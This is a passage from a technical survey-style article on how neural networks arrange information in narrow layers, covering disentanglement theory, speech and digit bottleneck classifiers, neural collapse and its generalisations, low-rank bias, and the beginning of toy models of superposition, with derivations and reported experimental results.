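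If two independent factors have the same normal distribution, rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives two new numbers that are also independent and normal, but each is a mixture of both factors. If the rule that generates the images reverses the rotation first, it produces the same images with the same frequencies. A method that is given only the images therefore cannot determine which pair of numbers is the original one.

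If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the pair, and convert back. Rotation alone would not work, because it would turn the square of possible values on its corner. The full map leaves (0.5, 0.5) where it is and moves (0.84, 0.5) to about (0.76, 0.76), so changing only the first factor changes both new numbers.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to disentangle factors. All six are variants of the variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the code and penalises codes that stray from a chosen distribution. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They also found no evidence that more disentangled codes reduced the number of examples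 needed to learn later tasks.

The theorem means that something besides the unlabelled data must select the axes, such as an assumption about how the factors combine or some labelled examples. As with linear codes, the two axes of a plot may therefore have no separate meanings. The theorem does not rule out success on real data, which may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, maintains this position and sets out the implications for practitioners.

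### Anchoring red to a chosen direction

A few labels can be enough to place a concept on a chosen axis. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained colour autoencoders with four- and five-unit codes, again normalised to length 1. They labelled roughly 83 of about 96,000 training samples per run as red, and added a loss that pulled the codes of those samples towards the first axis. In some experiments they also labelled about 108 samples as vibrant and pulled the codes of those samples towards the plane of the first two units. They report that this optional step organised the hues as a colour wheel, and that their interventions on red did not need it.

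These interventions test causally whether the decoder uses the chosen direction. In the four-unit network, Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the part of each code that pointed towards red. The error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network returned mid-grey. Errors for lime, purple, cyan and the greys stayed at zero to two decimal places. This model was the most selective of the best models from 60 runs, but the effect was consistent across all the runs, with a colour's similarity to red explaining about 95% of the variation in its error.

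Setting the weights of red's unit to zero raised the error by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, which is opposite red on the colour wheel. Removing a unit removes both ends of its axis, while the subtraction had affected only codes on red's side. In a second design, the researchers added losses that pushed other colours out of red's unit. Removing that unit then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan unaffected. The second design also had a fifth code unit and deeper encoders and decoders, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the added losses rather than the larger network.

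## Classifiers with a two-number layer: speech sounds and digits

Unlike an autoencoder, a classifier learns from class labels. To classify well through a two-unit layer, it must give different classes different codes, so we should expect separate groups in the plot. It is less obvious why the groups should form a ring, or why one class should lie next to another.

### Speech sounds through nine units and two

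Bai, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information*, trained networks to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech, such as the "s" and the "ee" in "see". The input was 286 numbers, the energies in 26 frequency bands at 11 moments spaced 10 milliseconds apart. These passed through a layer of 512 units, the bottleneck and another layer of 512 units to produce softmax scores for 49 phones, a few of which stood for kinds of silence. One network had nine bottleneck units and another had two. Both were full bottlenecks with logistic instead of linear units, so every number in the code lay between 0 and 1.

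Three years earlier, in *Analysis of a low-dimensional bottleneck neural network representation of speech*, Bai, Jančovič and colleagues (2015) measured how useful such codes are by feeding them to a separate, conventional speech recogniser in place of its usual 39 numbers. Those numbers are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the shape of a sound's spectrum, and their rates of change. The researchers also tried formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract.

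| Input to the recogniser | Numbers per moment | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs with rates of change | 39 | 70.95% |
| Nine-unit code | 9 | 70.57% |
| Nine-unit code with rates of change | 27 | 73.07% |
| Three-unit code | 3 | 60.94% |
| Three formant frequencies | 3 | 40.71% |

Bai and colleagues later wrote that the nine-unit code had outperformed the 39 MFCCs, but in these results it did so only when its rates of change were added. Still, the nine numbers alone nearly matched the 39. The network had some advantage because it was trained on phone labels, while MFCCs are computed by a fixed formula.

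Accuracy rose little beyond nine bottleneck units. In Bai's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Speech Analysis Using Very Low-Dimensional Bottleneck Features and Phone-Class Dependent Neural Networks*, networks with 512 units on either side of the bottleneck reached 64.6% accuracy with four bottleneck units, 70.1% with nine, 71.0% with 16 and 70.7% with 32. The 2018 study gives no accuracy for the two-unit network. Judging by the results for three and four units, its accuracy was probably below 61%, so the plot shows the code of a network that often confuses one phone with another.

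The training task also made a large difference. When Bai and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the sound instead of naming the phone, the best result was 56.8%, with a 16-unit bottleneck. A network with the same hidden layer sizes reached 69.7% when trained to name phones.

### How the phones were arranged

In the two-unit layer, vowels filled the upper left half of the square of possible codes. Nasals such as "m" were in the top right corner, strong fricatives such as "s" at the lower left, plosives such as "t" in the lower middle, and silence at the lower right. Some weak fricatives, such as "f", were mixed in with the plosives. The diagonal from top left to bottom right seemed to run from voiced sounds, in which the vocal cords vibrate, to unvoiced ones. Many codes lay along the edges of the square because the output of logistic units levels off near 0 and 1.

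Bai and colleagues also saw order within the groups. The layout of the vowels resembled the chart phoneticians use, with the tongue's height varying vertically and its front-to-back position varying horizontally. Among both plosives and strong fricatives, voiced sounds lay above unvoiced ones.

The researchers judged all this by eye, from one trained network, and some of the matches are better than others. From left to right, the plosives came in the order "d", "g", "b" in the voiced row and "t", "k", "p" in the unvoiced row. The researchers took this order to reflect where the mouth makes each sound (teeth, soft palate, lips), but the order from front to back is lips, teeth, soft palate. The rows roughly follow the frequency of each sound's burst of noise, which is typically highest for "t" and lowest for "p". That would be a natural order for a network whose input is energy by frequency.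 The shared order of the two rows is better evidence of structure, though it would happen by chance one time in six.

The axes also change meaning from group to group. Height in the plot corresponds to tongue position for vowels and to voicing for plosives. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the layer as a union of separate regions, each with its own local order. It is easier to find some match when the axes can take a new meaning in each group, so the broad groups are more convincing than the details inside them.

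The researchers checked how the later layers respond to positions in the plot. They kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for the code that made the network most confident of each phone. Most of these ideal codes lay close to the phone's class mean, usually a little further towards the edge of its region. The later layers receive only the two numbers, so this is good evidence that they classify points in those regions as the plot's labels suggest.

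The broad groups also appear in wide layers, so they do not depend on squeezing the sounds into two numbers. Bai and colleagues examined the 512-unit layers of the nine-unit network with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the classes. In the layers on both sides of the bottleneck, vowels, strong fricatives and silence formed the three corners of a triangle. The researchers report the same triangle in every hidden layer wider than about 30 units in networks of similar design. However, LDA favours separated classes by design, and a proper test of whether the narrow layer caused the groups would need a control network with no bottleneck anywhere.

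The narrow layer may have contributed more to the finer structure. Bai found individual phones more clearly structured in the two-unit code than in a two-dimensional LDA projection of the nine-unit code. This would be expected if training had to arrange all 49 phones in a plane, because a network with nine units can separate two phones along a direction that the projection omits.

### Spokes and clusters in digit classifiers

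The speech network has 512 nonlinear units after its two-unit layer, so it can assign almost any region of the square to any phone. Many image classifiers instead compute each class's score directly as a weighted sum of the two numbers, which restricts the possible arrangements of the classes much more.

Scholl (2024), in *Comparison of Embedded Spaces for Deep Learning Classification*, trained a small network of this kind on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Hinton and Salakhutdinov used. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, feed a layer of 256 units, then two linear units, then ten scores. The softmax loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. With this loss, the codes typically form ten spokes, one per digit, running outwards from near the origin.

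Center loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2016 for face recognition, shortens the spokes into compact clusters. It adds a second term to the softmax loss:

L = −ln p + (λ/2)‖z − c‖²,

where z is the code of an image, c is the mean code of its class, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The compactness of the clusters is therefore something that the designer asked for.

In *RBF-Softmax*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared several losses on MNIST using a six-layer convolutional network. Their method, RBF-softmax, computes each class's score from the distance between the code and a point representing that class.

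| Loss | Accuracy with two units | Accuracy with 32 units |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.74% | 99.27% |
| Center loss | 99.05% | 99.65% |
| RBF-softmax | 99.20% | 99.73% |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, center loss reduced the errors from 126 to 95 with two units and from 73 to 35 with 32 units. The three runs of each method with 32 units differed by no more than 0.05 percentage points, so the improvement at that width is unlikely to be chance. Two units are nearly enough for ten digits, but MNIST is an easy case. Scholl found it hard to get good two-dimensional codes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

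### Why the classes form a polygon

Each class j has a weight vector wⱼ with two entries and, for now, no bias. Its score at a code z is wⱼ·z, the sum of the products of matching entries. The class wins at z if its score is higher than every other class's.

Draw the ten weight vectors as points on a plane and stretch a rubber band around them. The area inside the band is their convex hull. Suppose that one of the points, w₁, is not a corner of the hull. It is then a weighted average of other points:

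w₁ = a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …,

where the a's are not negative and add up to 1. Taking the product with z on both sides gives

w₁·z = a₂(w₂·z) + a₃(w₃·z) + ….

The score of class 1 is the same weighted average of the other scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so class 1 never scores higher than all the others, whatever the code. But if w₁ is a corner, some straight line touches the hull only at w₁, and class 1 has the highest score for codes that point outwards at a right angle to that line.

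For each of the ten digits to have the highest score somewhere in the plane, all ten weight vectors must be corners, so they form a ten-sided polygon whose sides can differ in length. This result depends only on the two-unit layer and the linear scores without biases, so it would also hold for ten kinds of shoe or ten arbitrary groups of images.

It also explains the spokes. Doubling z doubles every score and leaves the winner unchanged, so each class wins in a wedge with its tip at the origin. Doubling z also doubles the winning class's lead, which brings its probability closer to 1, so moving a correctly classified code outwards always lowers the softmax loss a little. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this outward push becomes very weak once the correct score is much higher than the others. Codes of the same class can therefore remain at very different distances from the point that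 represents the class, forming a long streak instead of a compact cluster.

Scholl makes the plot more regular by setting the biases to zero and giving every weight vector length 1. The weight vectors then all lie on a circle, and different points on a circle are always the corners of a convex polygon. The restrictions therefore create the polygon before training starts, much as normalisation put the colour codes on a circle in the previous section. Scholl notes that these restrictions usually do not affect accuracy.

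### How biases let a class sit in the middle

Suppose nine digits have weight vectors of length 1, evenly spaced around the circle, and no biases, while the tenth has the weight vector (0, 0) and a bias of 5. The tenth digit then scores 5 everywhere. At the origin, the others score 0, so the tenth has a probability of about 94%. At distance 20 from the origin in the direction of another digit's weight vector, that digit scores 20 and has by far the highest probability. The tenth digit has the highest score in a nine-sided region around the origin, although its weight vector is well inside the hull.

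Biases in fact allow any layout. If each bias is −½‖wⱼ‖², the score of class j becomes

wⱼ·z − ½‖wⱼ‖² = ½‖z‖² − ½‖z − wⱼ‖².

The term ½‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the classifier predicts the class whose weight vector is nearest to the code. The ten weight vectors could then form a grid, and the classifier would still predict each class for codes near its own weight vector.

Scholl shows the same freedom with a different method. The designer picks a target point for each digit, training minimises the squared distance between codes and targets, and each input is classified as the digit whose target is nearest to its code. Scholl does this with targets on a grid and on a circle, so a ring layout is not a property of the digits themselves. Ordinary softmax training includes biases and could produce other layouts, but biases usually start at zero, which probably helps explain why spokes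 are so common.

### How crowded a ring can get

Suppose ten classes have weight vectors of length 1, evenly spaced at 36°, and no biases. A code of length r that points along its own class's weight vector scores r for that class and r cos 36° for the two neighboring classes. The gap is r(1 − cos 36°), or about 0.191r. The correct class's probability is about 77% for a code of length 10, 96% at length 20, and 99.9% at length 40.

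The gap also depends on the code's direction. At length 20, it is 3.8 in the middle of the wedge, 1.7 at ten degrees to one side, and zero at the border, 18 degrees from the middle. The loss therefore pulls codes towards the middle of the wedge as well as outwards, which is why the spokes are narrow.

The same numbers show how center loss shortens the clusters. Suppose the class mean is at distance 20 and λ is 0.01. Moving one image's code out to distance 30 lowers its softmax loss by only about 0.04 but raises the added term by 0.5, so the total loss is lower if the code stays near the mean. The added term does not specify where the mean should be, so the clusters stay arranged around the origin, as the linear scores require.

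With a hundred classes, the spacing is 3.6 degrees and the gap shrinks to 0.002r. Codes must be about 97 times as long to keep the same gap, so a length of 20 becomes roughly 1,900. For a large number of classes n, the gap is close to 2π²r/n², so doubling the number of classes requires codes about four times as long to keep the gap the same. Longer weight vectors would have the same effect as longer codes, but neither would widen the wedges, so an error of 1.8 degrees in a code's direction would still be enough to reach the border. Layers with more dimensions have more room, and a later section covers the best arrangements for them.

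### The same encoder trained on two tasks

Two small experiments in the appendix of *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) separate the effect of the task from that of the encoder's design. The paper mainly presents a collection of activations from about 1,700 image models. Both experiments use an encoder with four convolutional layers, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one, the encoder feeds a small classifier, and in the other, it feeds a decoder that reconstructs the image.

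They examined each layer at three stages of training with t-SNE, which they used to arrange points along a single line so that similar ones stay close together. The classifier's codes had no visible order at the start. By the end, each class formed a compact cluster at the encoder's output, and the later layers only changed the order of the clusters. The autoencoder's codes showed no such clusters, apart from modest grouping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which the researchers attribute to visual similarity between images in the same class.

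Pandolfo and colleagues call the encoder's output a "semantic bottleneck", but they neither state its width nor vary it, so their comparison doesn't test the effect of narrow layers. It does support the view that labels, more than the shape of the network, produce separate classes. The evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which can exaggerate the separation between clusters, but the researchers applied the same method to both networks. The gap of 13 percentage points between the two kinds of speech network also supports this view, and it does not depend on a plot.

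### Which classes become neighbours

Ten digits can be arranged around a ring in 181,440 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. If all the digits were equally easy to tell apart, every order would allow the same loss. But some pairs of real digits are harder to tell apart than others, so training can favor some orders.

If an image is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, and those digits are neighbours on an evenly spaced ring, the network can place the code far out on the border between their wedges. Each digit then has a probability of almost ½, and the average loss is close to ln 2, or 0.69. If the digits are on opposite sides of the ring, no code gives both a high probability. The best choice is the origin, where all ten digits have a probability of 1/10 and the loss is ln 10, or 2.30. The loss on ambiguous images is therefore lower when easily confused digits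 are neighbours.

A ring can satisfy only some of these preferences, because each digit has just two neighbours. If 3, 5 and 8 all resemble one another, at least one pair of them cannot be neighbours. Training may also miss the best order, because once the spokes have formed, two digits can swap places only by crossing the codes of other digits, which would temporarily raise the loss. The order may therefore depend partly on the random starting weights.

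The experiments give mixed evidence on how strongly similarity determines the order. In the CIFAR-10 classifier of Pandolfo and colleagues, the six animal classes formed one group and the four vehicle classes another, although the labels did not include either group. Ten classes in random order along a line would split this way about once in 105 tries. The speech network also put similar sounds together.

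Zhang and colleagues found much less order in a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They compared the similarities between its class weight vectors with those between the class names in WordNet, a database of word meanings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was only 0.17 for softmax training and 0.36 for RBF-softmax. The network's final layer was far wider than two units, so it did not limit each class to a few neighbours. The low agreement does not rule out an order based on appearance, because things with similar meanings can look quite different.

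In a typical plot of digits, the linear scores and the lack of biases force the polygon, the softmax loss stretches the codes into spokes, and center loss gathers them into clusters. Only the order of the digits, and any unevenness in their spacing, might reflect the images. To test this, one could train the network many times from different starting weights and count how often each pair of digits ends up side by side. If the order were random, any given pair would be neighbours in two runs out of nine on average.

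## When a layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes

In a layer with two units, the ten digit classes lie on a ring, where each has two close neighbours. With nine or more units, all ten classes can be equally far apart, and classifiers tend towards this arrangement when training continues well after they label every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this tendency in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It concerns the last layer before the class scores and has four parts. The activations of each class shrink towards their class mean. The class means become equally far from their overall average and from one another. Each class's weight vector comes to point in the direction from that average to the class mean. The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the example's activations.

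The class means then form a regular simplex, the shape that continues the series of line segment, equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron.

### Why ten classes need nine dimensions

Let u₁, …, u_K be the class means, measured from their overall average and scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of them. These vectors add up to zero, so

0 = ‖u₁ + … + u_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c.

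The first term comes from the K products of a vector with itself, and the second from the K(K − 1) products of two different vectors. So c = −1/(K − 1). With three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart, and with ten, they are about 96 degrees apart.

To count the dimensions, suppose that some weighted sum a₁u₁ + … + a_Ku_K is zero. Taking the product with u_j gives a_j(1 − c) + c(a₁ + … + a_K) = 0. The second term is the same for every j, so all the weights are equal. The only linear relation between the vectors is therefore that they add up to zero, so they span K − 1 dimensions and cannot fit in a layer with fewer units.

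If a code and its class's weight vector both have length 1 and point the same way, the correct class scores 1 and each of the other nine scores −0.11. The gap is 1.11, compared with 0.19 on the ring. A code of length 4.8 therefore gives the correct class a probability of 96%, which required a length of 20 on the ring.

### The simplex does not need a narrow layer

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) explained the symmetry in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, using a model that leaves out the images. They treat each training example's last-layer activations as numbers that training can set directly, assuming the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any activations. Training minimises the softmax loss plus L2 penalties on the activations, weights and biases. If all classes have the same number of examples and the layer has at least K units, only collapsed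 arrangements reach the lowest loss. With more than K units, every other flat point is a saddle, as in Baldi and Hornik's linear autoencoder, so gradient descent should find a collapsed arrangement.

ResNet18, a common image classifier, usually has 512 units in its last layer. When it was trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its activations collapsed under three different training algorithms. Zhu and colleagues then cut the last layer to ten units, one per class, in a ResNet18 trained on MNIST and a larger ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. This removed 20.7% of the parameters of the smaller network and 4.5% of those of the larger one. The activations still collapsed, and accuracy stayed about the same. The narrow layer did not cause the collapse, since it also happened with 512 units. The ten class means in a collapsed 512-unit layer span only nine dimensions, so ten units are enough to hold them.

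The collapse also depends little on the images. When Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, networks that were wide enough memorised the labels and their activations still collapsed. The class means approached the corners of a simplex even though each class was an arbitrary tenth of the images. Collapse on the training set is also a poor predictor of accuracy on new images, since the three training algorithms all produced it but reached notably different test accuracies.

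### When there are too many classes for a simplex

More than d + 1 classes cannot be equally spaced in d dimensions. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) works out which arrangement replaces equal spacing. It considers networks that keep every last-layer activation vector and every weight vector at length 1, as is common in face recognition, and that divide the scores by a small number τ, the temperature. Without this division, the scores would be too close together. For example, with ten classes and a gap of 1.11 between the correct class's score and each of the others, the correct class would get a probability of only 25%. Dividing by τ = 0.05 increases the gap to 22.

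A low temperature also concentrates the loss on the examples with the smallest gaps, because an example with gap g adds roughly e^(−g/τ) to the loss. An example with a gap of 0.5 adds about seven times as much as one with a gap of 0.6 when τ = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as much when τ = 0.01. As τ approaches zero, minimising the loss therefore amounts to making the smallest gap as large as possible.

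A class's margin, its largest possible gap, is the distance from its weight vector to the convex hull of the other weight vectors. Let w be the class's weight vector and p the nearest point to it in that hull. Since p is a weighted average of the other vectors, the class's lead over p is the same weighted average of its leads over the other classes, so its smallest lead cannot exceed its lead over p. For a code of length 1, the lead over p is at most the distance from w to p. A code of length 1 that points from p towards w reaches this limit, and the class's lead over every other class is then at least as large. In the plane without biases, a class can win somewhere only if its weight vector is a corner of the hull of all the weight vectors, and the margin measures how far that corner sticks out.

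Jiang and colleagues call an arrangement a softmax code if it maximizes the smallest of these margins. They proved that the best weight vectors always form such a code when the activations can lie anywhere on a sphere and τ approaches zero. They also worked out the code's form in three cases.

| Best arrangement | Units for 10 classes | Margin | Units for 100 classes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
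| Regular polygon | 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Points on the coordinate axes | 5 to 8 | 1 | 50 to 98 | 1 |
| Regular simplex | 9 or more | 1.11 | 99 or more | 1.01 |

With five units, for example, ten classes can sit at +1 and −1 on each of the five axes. Each class is then opposite one other class and at a right angle to the other eight. For ten classes, going from nine units to five reduces the margin by only a tenth, while going from five to two reduces the remaining margin by four-fifths. Crowding is therefore a problem in very narrow layers. Jiang and colleagues' bounds imply that the number of units needed for a given margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes.

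In between these cases, the best arrangement may have no simple formula, and some classes' vectors may be free to move without making it worse. Jiang and colleagues proved that for each class that lacks this freedom, the activations shrink to a single point. That point coincides with the class's weight vector if the softmax code also solves the Tammes problem, which is to place points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The code does so for polygons and simplexes, and Jiang and colleagues conjecture that it always does.

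Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. They trained a ResNet18 with a ten-dimensional last layer on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. At low temperatures, the activations collapsed within each class, the weight vectors lined up with the class means, and the smallest margin approached the best value a numerical search could find. Low temperatures were also necessary for high test accuracy. They saw the same pattern in two other kinds of network. It also appeared with 200 classes of photographs in ten dimensions and with the faces of 10,000 people in 512 dimensions. In these tests, the narrow layer was an extra linear layer just before the class scores.

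However, the regular shape depends on keeping all vectors at length 1. When Jiang and colleagues trained a two-unit network on 30 classes and replaced this constraint with ordinary L2 penalties, the class means had unequal lengths and appeared unevenly spaced. The same happened in the model with free activations, so the images did not cause this. An uneven polygon in a two-unit plot therefore does not necessarily mean that some classes are more alike than others.

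### Which class takes which position

On a simplex, all pairs of classes are equally far apart, so it makes no difference which class sits at which corner. When a layer has too few dimensions for a simplex, some pairs are closer than others. Jiang and colleagues tested which classes end up next to each other by training a ResNet18 with a two-unit layer on four CIFAR-10 classes (automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks). The best arrangement is a square, and cats and dogs were at neighbouring corners in all five runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they are neighbours in two of the three possible arrangements, so five random arrangements would all put them side by side about 13% of the time.

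A second experiment added deer and horses. In all five runs, cats were next to dogs, automobiles next to trucks, and deer next to horses. Only 8 of the 60 possible orders around a hexagon put all three pairs together, so five random orders would all do so about once in 24,000 tries. Similarity between classes clearly influenced the order.

Jiang and colleagues also fixed the weight vectors in advance and trained only the rest of the network. With four classes, test accuracy was 89.95% when cats were opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% in the two other arrangements. With six classes, it was 86.37% when the similar pairs were far apart, compared with 91.60% and 91.95% for two other orders. The order that training finds by itself is therefore also useful.

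The free-activation model cannot explain this preference, because it contains no images and swapping two classes does not change its loss. Its symmetric optimum, like the polygon in two dimensions, therefore contains no information about what the classes mean.

The plot can show a wide gap between clusters even when there is no gap in the range of possible images. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that minimising the softmax loss maximises the information that the last layer before the scores carries about the class. In wide or nearly noise-free layers, maximising this information stretches the representation near class boundaries and compresses it elsewhere. So if a 4 changed gradually into a 9, its code would cross the space between the two clusters quickly.

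### Original classes inside merged ones

If collapse were complete, the last layer would retain only each training image's label. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning, for example airplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the usual measures showed collapse into five clusters at the corners of a simplex.

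Each cluster still consisted of two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues split every cluster in two with t-SNE and a standard clustering algorithm, without using the original labels, and then fitted a linear probe to the ten resulting groups. With the most favourable matching of groups to class names, the probe identified the original class of more than 93% of test images, nearly as many as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

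Early in training, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and the five merged labels dominated only later. When the researchers instead split each class at random into two labels, the activations again formed ten clusters before separating into twenty, and traces of the ten remained at the end.

Yang and colleagues found this leftover structure in two families of networks, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. It also depended on how different the merged classes were. When they trained on the 20 official groups of similar classes in CIFAR-100, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains separated from the bicycles. Classes within a group separated much better when the groups were five classes chosen at random.

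The network can give airplanes and dogs the same label without distinguishing them, so it may not use what the probe found. The result also shows that a plot can miss a lot of structure, since all of this was inside what looked like five compact points.

### Low rank without a built-in bottleneck

Neural collapse confines the class means of a wide last layer to K − 1 dimensions. L2 penalties can have a similar effect on the middle layers of a deep network. Suppose a stack of L linear layers scales one direction by a total factor of s. The sum of squared weights is smallest when every layer scales it by s^(1/L), which gives a total of L × s^(2/L). With one layer, the penalty for scaling a direction by 4 is 16 times the penalty for scaling it by 1, but with ten layers it is only 1.3 times as large. As the network gets deeper, the penalty depends less on how strongly it scales each direction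 and more on how many directions it passes through, which is the rank.

In 2022, Jacot extended this idea to nonlinear networks by defining the bottleneck rank of a function. This is the smallest k for which the function can be written as an encoder with k outputs followed by a decoder with k inputs. Both must be continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces, like the functions that ReLU networks compute, which rules out tricks such as interleaving decimals. Jacot argued that in very deep networks, the L2 penalty favours functions with a low bottleneck rank, and that the middle layers come to use about that many dimensions, however wide they are.

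The bottleneck rank of a classifier can be very small. An encoder could give ten well-separated classes the codes 1 to 10 along a line, and a nonlinear decoder could turn each code into the right scores, so the rank would be one. But the decoder's output would have to change steeply between neighbouring codes, which takes large weights, so a network of ordinary depth may do better with more dimensions.

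Low rank and full collapse can conflict, because a fully collapsed layer needs about as many dimensions as there are classes. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, compared the two in a model with free activations followed by several penalised layers, with ReLUs between them. The model uses squared error and has no biases, so under full collapse the class means are at right angles and span K dimensions, one per class, in every layer. They constructed a low-rank arrangement with a lower loss than full collapse.

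Ten classes can be represented in five dimensions by assigning each class a different one of the ten possible pairs of five items, A to E. In the middle layers, class AB has the activations (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), class AC has (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and so on, up to scaling. The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair, with weight −1 on the items in that pair and +1 on the other three. At unit AB, class AB produces −2, a class that shares one item with it produces 0, and a class that shares neither item, such as CD, produces 2. The ReLU then replaces −2 with 0. The ten resulting patterns are linearly independent, so the final layer can compute ten separate scores from them.

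Súkeník and colleagues proved that this kind of arrangement beats full collapse with three layers and at least ten classes, or with four or more layers and at least six classes. The arrangement's rank grows only with the square root of the number of classes, so 100 dimensions are enough for 4,950 classes. In the best solutions, the last-layer activations of each class still shrink to a point, which is one part of neural collapse.

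This result is consistent with the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, which covers a single layer of weights after the free activations. The disagreement is about which model describes real networks. Súkeník and colleagues report that gradient descent found solutions of very low rank in their model and in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Strong penalties, high learning rates and narrow layers favoured low rank, while the opposite settings led to higher rank and often to full collapse. They conclude that when training produces full collapse across the layers, it is because of how gradient descent searches, not because full collapse has the lowest loss.

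The pair arrangement also shows that classes can have nearby codes without being similar. The code of AB is 60 degrees from those of the six classes that share a letter with it, such as AC, and at a right angle to those of the other three, such as CD. These angles don't reflect any likeness between the classes, because the model contains no images and any class could take any pair. A researcher who found this pattern in a middle layer might reasonably, but wrongly, look for something that the six closer classes have in common.

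### Tight clusters can hold more information

In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested the intuitive idea that a layer with tighter clusters carries less information about the input. They trained around 500 models with eight designs on five datasets of images or text. They measured tightness by comparing the spread within classes with the distances between class means. To keep the mutual information finite, they used networks that add noise to their activations or multiply their activations by noise.

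Tighter clusters mostly went with more information about the input. In networks with added noise, the rank correlation between mutual information and the spread of the clusters was −0.75 on the training data and −0.83 on the test data. With multiplied noise, it was −0.46 on the training data. The correlation was positive in some training set-ups, and Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises affects both mutual information and cluster spread.

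A tight cluster can carry more information about the input than a wide one, because the information depends on the spread of the noiseless codes relative to the noise. Suppose that the noiseless codes of one class are normally distributed along a line with standard deviation σ, and that the network adds normal noise with standard deviation ν. Within the class, the noisy code carries ½ log₂(1 + σ²/ν²) bits about the input. With σ = 0.01 and ν = 0.001, that is about 3.3 bits. With σ and ν both equal to 1, the cluster is more than 100 times as wide but carries only half a bit. A plot of the clusters shows their total spread but not how much of it is noise.

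In the merged CIFAR-10 classes, too, the differences inside each cluster were small but clear enough for a probe to read. Adilova and colleagues caution that estimates of mutual information in many dimensions depend heavily on the method. Still, their results are good reason not to treat tight clusters as evidence that a network has discarded the details of its inputs.

### Language models: thousands of classes

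A language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a classifier with one class per token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small language models on simple synthetic children's stories with 29,233 different tokens. Their last layers had between 64 and 1,024 units, while a simplex with one vertex per token would need 29,232 dimensions.

Even a layer that wide could not collapse completely. Over half the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows only about three-quarters of the time. The same context always produces the same activations, which cannot lie at both the mean for the comma and the mean for another token. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and training usually stops long before a language model predicts every training token correctly.

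Wu and Papyan nevertheless found partial collapse, which increased with model size and training. The activations before each token became less spread out relative to the distances between class means, and the class means spread more evenly over a sphere. The token with the nearest class mean also matched the model's prediction more often. But the class means did not line up with the weight vectors of their tokens or become equally spaced. As the models grew, the average overlap between pairs of class means fell but varied more from pair to pair, which suggests that the remaining overlap was concentrated in particular pairs.

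Models with more even spacing also predicted new text better. To separate this from the effect of size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Evenness of spacing still accounted for about 49% of the variation in loss on new text, a correlation that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002). Each copy had only two layers and was trained for one pass, and even the largest model in the study had 205 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger language models.

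## Many sparse features in a small layer: pentagons and circles of months

A classifier assigns one label to each image, but a single input often has several properties at once. A page of text may mention January, snow and football but not thousands of other things. Interpretability researchers call such properties features, and a feature is sparse if most inputs lack it. In superposition, a network stores more sparse features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, with some interference between them. Superposition can arrange features in regular polygons that look like the class polygons of two-unit digit classifiers but have a different cause.

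### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to plot. Each input is a list x of feature values. A value is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A small linear layer computes the code Wx, and the output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

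where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared error between output and input, with extra weight on the more important features.

Each feature has its own vector, a column of W. An active feature adds its vector to the code, and the decoder computes its output for each feature from the dot product of the code with that feature's vector. Because the encoder and decoder share their weights, the angles between these vectors help determine how much one active feature changes the output for another, unlike the angles in an ordinary linear autoencoder's code.

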